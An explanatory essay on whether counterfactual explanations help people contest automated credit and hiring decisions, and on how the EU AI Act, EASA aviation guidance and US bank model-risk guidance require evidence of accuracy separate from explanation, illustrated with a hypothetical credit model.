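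His evidence that people can't use technical explanations comes largely from studies of lawyers. When researchers showed them texts in which software had highlighted the important passages, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. Tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike the arguments they normally work with. This is good evidence that the format doesn't suit legal argument, but weaker evidence about borrowers, who might find a simple counterfactual clear.

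A more serious problem is that justifying a decision separately from how it was reached can hide the real reason for it. A lender might refuse an applicant because of her ethnicity and then justify the refusal by her debt. The facts, the policy and the argument could all be sound, yet the refusal would be illegal, because its legality under discrimination law depends on what actually led to it. The CJEU and Regulation B both require lenders to report the factors they actually used, and a convincing justification may not do this. The risk would grow if lenders adopted Górski's suggestion that language models could draft the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation software. He proposes logical rules to constrain these models because they sometimes invent facts, but a text without invented facts could still leave out the real reason.

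A lender could avoid this problem by giving reasons that are both real and legally sufficient. The wording above does so, because the lender's rule really is a subtraction. Doing this is much harder with a model that nobody can interpret, since the lender may not know the real reasons.

### Explanations as a way to find violations

The main reply to these criticisms is that people can't challenge a violation they don't know about. The CJEU reasoned this way in CK's case, holding that the right to contest a decision would not fully protect people who could not first understand the reasons for it. The case supports the point, because the Austrian court saw something was wrong by comparing the agency's information with the refusal.

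Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine how well counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. They ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. This partly answers the proofs in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, which show that a conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition usually proves only an error somewhere near the person's case. Such an error would not justify reversing the decision, but it could well be a reason to review it.

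Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. Suppose an employer's software rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. That fact gives him a clear reason to demand a review, and he can understand it without statistics.

But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. The software might also have accepted Kenji if he had had one more year of experience. If this is the smallest change that reverses the result, a program that looks for the smallest change will report it and not mention race. The employer may also prefer this explanation. One counterfactual will rarely both help applicants succeed next time and reveal discrimination, because advice usually concerns things people can change, such as experience, while evidence of discrimination mostly concerns things they can't.

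Testing one forbidden feature at a time may miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testers would discover this only by changing both features at once. If each feature has only one alternative value, three features give 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

A counterfactual explanation sometimes establishes only part of a legal case. Kyle Behm, an American who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Even if he could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would still have to show that his condition had affected the result and did not matter for the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help him show this, but an applicant with the same explanation and no such reports might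 have no case.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask a model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Behm could then ask about his personality test instead of being told that a doctorate would have got him the job. This would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient explanation, but case workers cost money. The number of questions would also need a limit, because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is reasonable.

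Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals a poor way to find mistakes in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt compared with her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but the bank might give her a different one. Similarly, the loan applicant would notice that something was wrong if told "We would have approved you with a debt of 25", because she owes 3, but not if told "We would have approved you with an income of 50", which is equally true. As a simpler safeguard, they recommend that the bank show applicants the information it holds about them and ask whether it is correct.

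## Legal duties to show that a system works

People usually ask for an explanation after a decision has gone against them. Regulators also want evidence, before and during a system's use, that it performs well enough for its purpose. The EU's AI Act, European aviation guidance and US banking guidance all treat this evidence as separate from explanation, so a developer can't substitute one for the other.

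### Accuracy and explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed rules concern high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring models. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that buys a credit model is a deployer, and a lender that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also write instructions for use that treat performance and explanation as separate items. The performance item covers the system's tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change the results. The explanation item covers the system's technical ability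 to provide information that helps explain its output, and is required only "where applicable". The performance item has no such exception, so every provider of a high-risk system must report its tested accuracy, even if the system cannot provide information that explains its output.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It sets no figures, because a suitable level for sorting job applications may be far too low for detecting tumours. The provider must declare both the level and the metric. The choice of metric matters because, if 95% of borrowers repay, a program that approves everybody is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters. The Act leaves this problem to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission must encourage others to develop.

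Robustness has a wider meaning in Article 15 of the EU AI Act than in proofs about neural networks. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and a provider may achieve it with a backup system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, and tries to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. A proof that small changes to an image don't change how a network classifies it would be only part of the evidence required.

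### What a declaration of conformity attests

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems this involves a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to do these assessments. Under Article 43, however, providers of credit models and most other stand-alone high-risk systems do the assessment themselves.

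Under Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It then examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the system as documented.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 47, this document identifies the system and states that it meets the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including those on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years and takes responsibility for compliance by drawing it up. *Annex V EU declaration of conformity* adds that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility".

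The declaration concerns the system, not its individual outputs. The provider signs it before most applicants have applied, so the declaration cannot confirm that a particular applicant's score is right. A declared accuracy of 94% is consistent with about six wrong decisions in every hundred.

### The presumption of conformity

Since "appropriate" is vague, the Act relies on *harmonised standards*, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that it reviews each finished standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence otherwise.

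The first of these standards, EN 18286, written by CEN and CENELEC, appeared in July 2026. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision.

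The duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3 of the chapter, whereas the declaration of conformity concerns Section 2. A provider that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to manage quality properly, but this presumption does not extend to its model's accuracy. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a standard on risk management as still under development. The standards catalogue iTeh Standards gives planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and May 2027 for the standard on logging (the records a system keeps of its operation).

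These delays are one reason the EU postponed the rules. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), mentions late standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The December 2027 date applies to credit models and other stand-alone systems. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the copy of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

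Systems already on the market on these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without anyone assessing it under the Act.

### Assurance in aviation

These provisions largely exclude aircraft, which the AI Act leaves to aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing specifications that follow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

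Engineers who write conventional flight software can trace each part of the code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the individual weights of a trained neural network, so developers need other evidence that training produced what they intended. EASA's guidance on machine learning calls this *learning assurance* and has treated explainability as a separate concept since the agency's first guidance in 2021. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a talk by Brat comparing the 2021 guidance with research at NASA, covers learning assurance, explainability and the mitigation of safety risks as different topics.

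A 2026 EASA paper for civil aviation authorities describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared *operational domain*, the conditions for which its developers designed it. The evidence includes written requirements, verification and validation, robustness tests, monitoring, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. Transparency and explainability, by contrast, concern the information users and authorities need to understand the system.

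Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway, and its declared operational domain is daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. Assurance evidence might show that it misidentifies the runway once in 100,000 approaches under those conditions. The system might also explain its output by outlining on the pilot's screen the area it identifies as the runway. The outline helps the pilot notice if the system has picked a taxiway on this approach, which the test results cannot show, but she needs those results to know how often such errors happen. In fog, the test results no longer apply, although the system may still draw an outline that looks just as neat.

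The pilot therefore needs to see the outline and also know the limits of the tests. This fits EASA's advice to consider its themes together rather than as separate checklists.

These ideas are not yet binding rules for aircraft. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says the second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. The agency also plans to require more evidence for systems with more authority or a greater effect on safety.

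### Three tests for a bank's model

US bank regulators have asked for similar evidence since before the current wave of AI. They use the term *model risk* for the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. Their main guidance from 2011 was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Like the earlier letter, it covers three kinds of test:

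- *Conceptual soundness*: reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and the tests its developers ran.
- *Outcomes analysis*: they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, for instance whether borrowers repaid.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Explanation belongs mainly to the review of conceptual soundness, where the guidance mentions measures of interpretability as one option alongside comparing the model with others. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Outcomes analysis would have confirmed the pneumonia model's prediction that asthmatics rarely die, because they rarely did in the hospitals' records, but a review of the model's design could have found the problem. A model whose assumptions all look sensible may still predict badly, which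 only the outcomes would reveal.

The guidance also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misuse it. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to all banks, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*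 (2026).

Under the new guidance, simple arithmetic is not a model, and neither are fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance would probably not cover the lender's rule of subtracting debt from income, even though that rule led the lender to refuse an applicant who should have had the loan.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the regulators planned to ask for information about them. A bank therefore has detailed advice on testing a statistical credit model, but none in this guidance on testing a chatbot that discusses loans with customers.

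### A credit model with good scores and missing evidence

Suppose a software company starts selling a new credit model in 2028 to a lender in the EU and a large bank in the United States. The company tested the model on 10,000 past loans, a fifth of which had defaulted, and it correctly predicted the outcome of 94% of them. Every refusal comes with *reason codes*, short statements such as "debt too high" that truthfully name the factors that most affected the decision. The company has tested the model's accuracy and explained its decisions, but it has neglected three other duties.

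The company has no proper documentation of where the test loans came from. Under the amended AI Act, the technical documentation must show that the system meets the requirements. Without that documentation, the company has nothing to examine in its self-assessment and no sound basis for signing the declaration. The gap also makes the 94% accuracy figure hard to interpret. If half of the test loans had also been in the training data, and the model had memorised them, it would have been right about all of those and only 88% of the rest, so its accuracy on new applicants would be about 88%.

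American banks that buy models face the same difficulty. SR 26-2 acknowledges that sellers may not share a model's code or data, but still advises banks to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to compare its results with real outcomes.

The company has also neglected *data governance*, the work of making sure that data suit their purpose. Nearly all of its test loans went to homeowners.

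| Applicants | Test loans | Right in the test | Share of the EU lender's applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 9,500 | 95% | 50% |
| Renters | 500 | 75% | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

Half of the EU lender's applicants rent their homes, so it should expect an accuracy of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%. The lender cannot learn this from the reason codes, even if they correctly state the model's reasons. The AI Act requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and the instructions must report performance for particular groups where appropriate. The American guidance includes the choice of data in conceptual soundness. An aviation regulator might object that the evidence does not cover the whole operational domain.

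To find out whether the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as sensitive. The Omnibus lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Finally, nobody monitors the model. Suppose it approves 1,000 people a month for the American bank, and 5% of them, or 50, normally default. Then interest rates rise, and 90 of the next 1,000 default. If borrowers defaulted independently at the old rate, the number would usually vary by only about 7 either way, so 90 is very unlikely to be chance. Anyone who compared predictions with outcomes would see the problem, but only after enough time had passed for the loans to go bad. The reason codes would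 look the same, because the model still applies the same weights to the same factors.

The AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include a plan for monitoring the system after its sale. The company has therefore failed to comply in all three respects. The guidance for the American bank, by contrast, is not enforceable, but regulators could step in if the bank's neglect became an unsafe practice or broke another law.

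### Compliant systems that are wrong

Suppose the company corrects all this. It documents its data, retrains the model on a representative set of loans, reaches 94% accuracy for both homeowners and renters, and monitors the results. If the model assesses 100,000 applicants, it will be wrong about roughly 6,000 of them, and the declaration of conformity will still be true. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's debt and she is refused, she may be one of the 6,000, but her refusal doesn't show that the model fails to comply with the AI Act.

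The Act allows for such errors. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and systems that are "as resilient as possible", but it doesn't require every output to be correct. A stricter rule would be hard to write for lending, because even the best possible model can't predict with certainty which borrowers will lose their jobs.

Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority may find that a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests even though it "complies with this Regulation" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*). The authority must then require the company responsible to remove the risk. SR 26-2 similarly acknowledges that, for banks, material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

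Non-compliance also does not show that a particular output is wrong. When the undocumented model approved an applicant who later repaid, the approval was correct, and writing the missing documents afterwards would not have changed that.

### Whether certification becomes paperwork

Critics of this kind of regulation worry that companies will produce the required documents without improving their systems, and some features of the AI Act support the worry. The provider of a credit model assesses its own compliance, largely by examining documents it wrote. Where a notified body is involved, it also works mainly from documents, because Annex VII requires it to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. The first harmonised standard concerns how a company is run, which does not guarantee that its models are good.

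*Article 15*, a guide by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the evidence for compliance into yes-or-no items and items that need judgement. The yes-or-no items include whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. The items that need judgement include whether the accuracy is suitable for the intended use, and whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios. A company could therefore get a "yes" for documenting that its tumour detector misses half of all tumours. Protecting patients depends on the judgements, but these take more expertise and are easier to dispute, so a busy assessor may be tempted to rely on the yes-or-no items.

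People have also questioned who writes the standards. A European Ombudsman document describes a complainant who asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. If companies dominated such a committee, they could choose tests that their products already pass. But a complaint about the process is not evidence that the resulting standards are weak.

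There is little direct evidence on whether the procedure reduces errors. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can compare the error rates of systems that went through the procedure with those of systems that didn't. The preamble to the Omnibus confirms that compliance has been burdensome, but this does not show that it is useless.

The best reply is that some of the documents contain claims that other people can test. Suppose the provider of a diagnostic system declares an accuracy of 94%, and a hospital has its doctors recheck a random 1,000 of the system's scans. They should find about 940 right answers. If they find 850, the shortfall is far too large to be due to chance, and the hospital has strong evidence that the system does not perform as declared on its patients. A promise of only "high accuracy" would have been harder to test. Documents can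 also help people find problems they would otherwise miss. In the credit example, a simple list of where the test loans came from would have revealed the shortage of renters.

This reply is stronger for a declared error rate than for a certificate that a company manages quality well, and it depends on deployers checking the figures. Some can check them only in part. A lender, for instance, can compare its decisions with later outcomes only for the applicants it approved.
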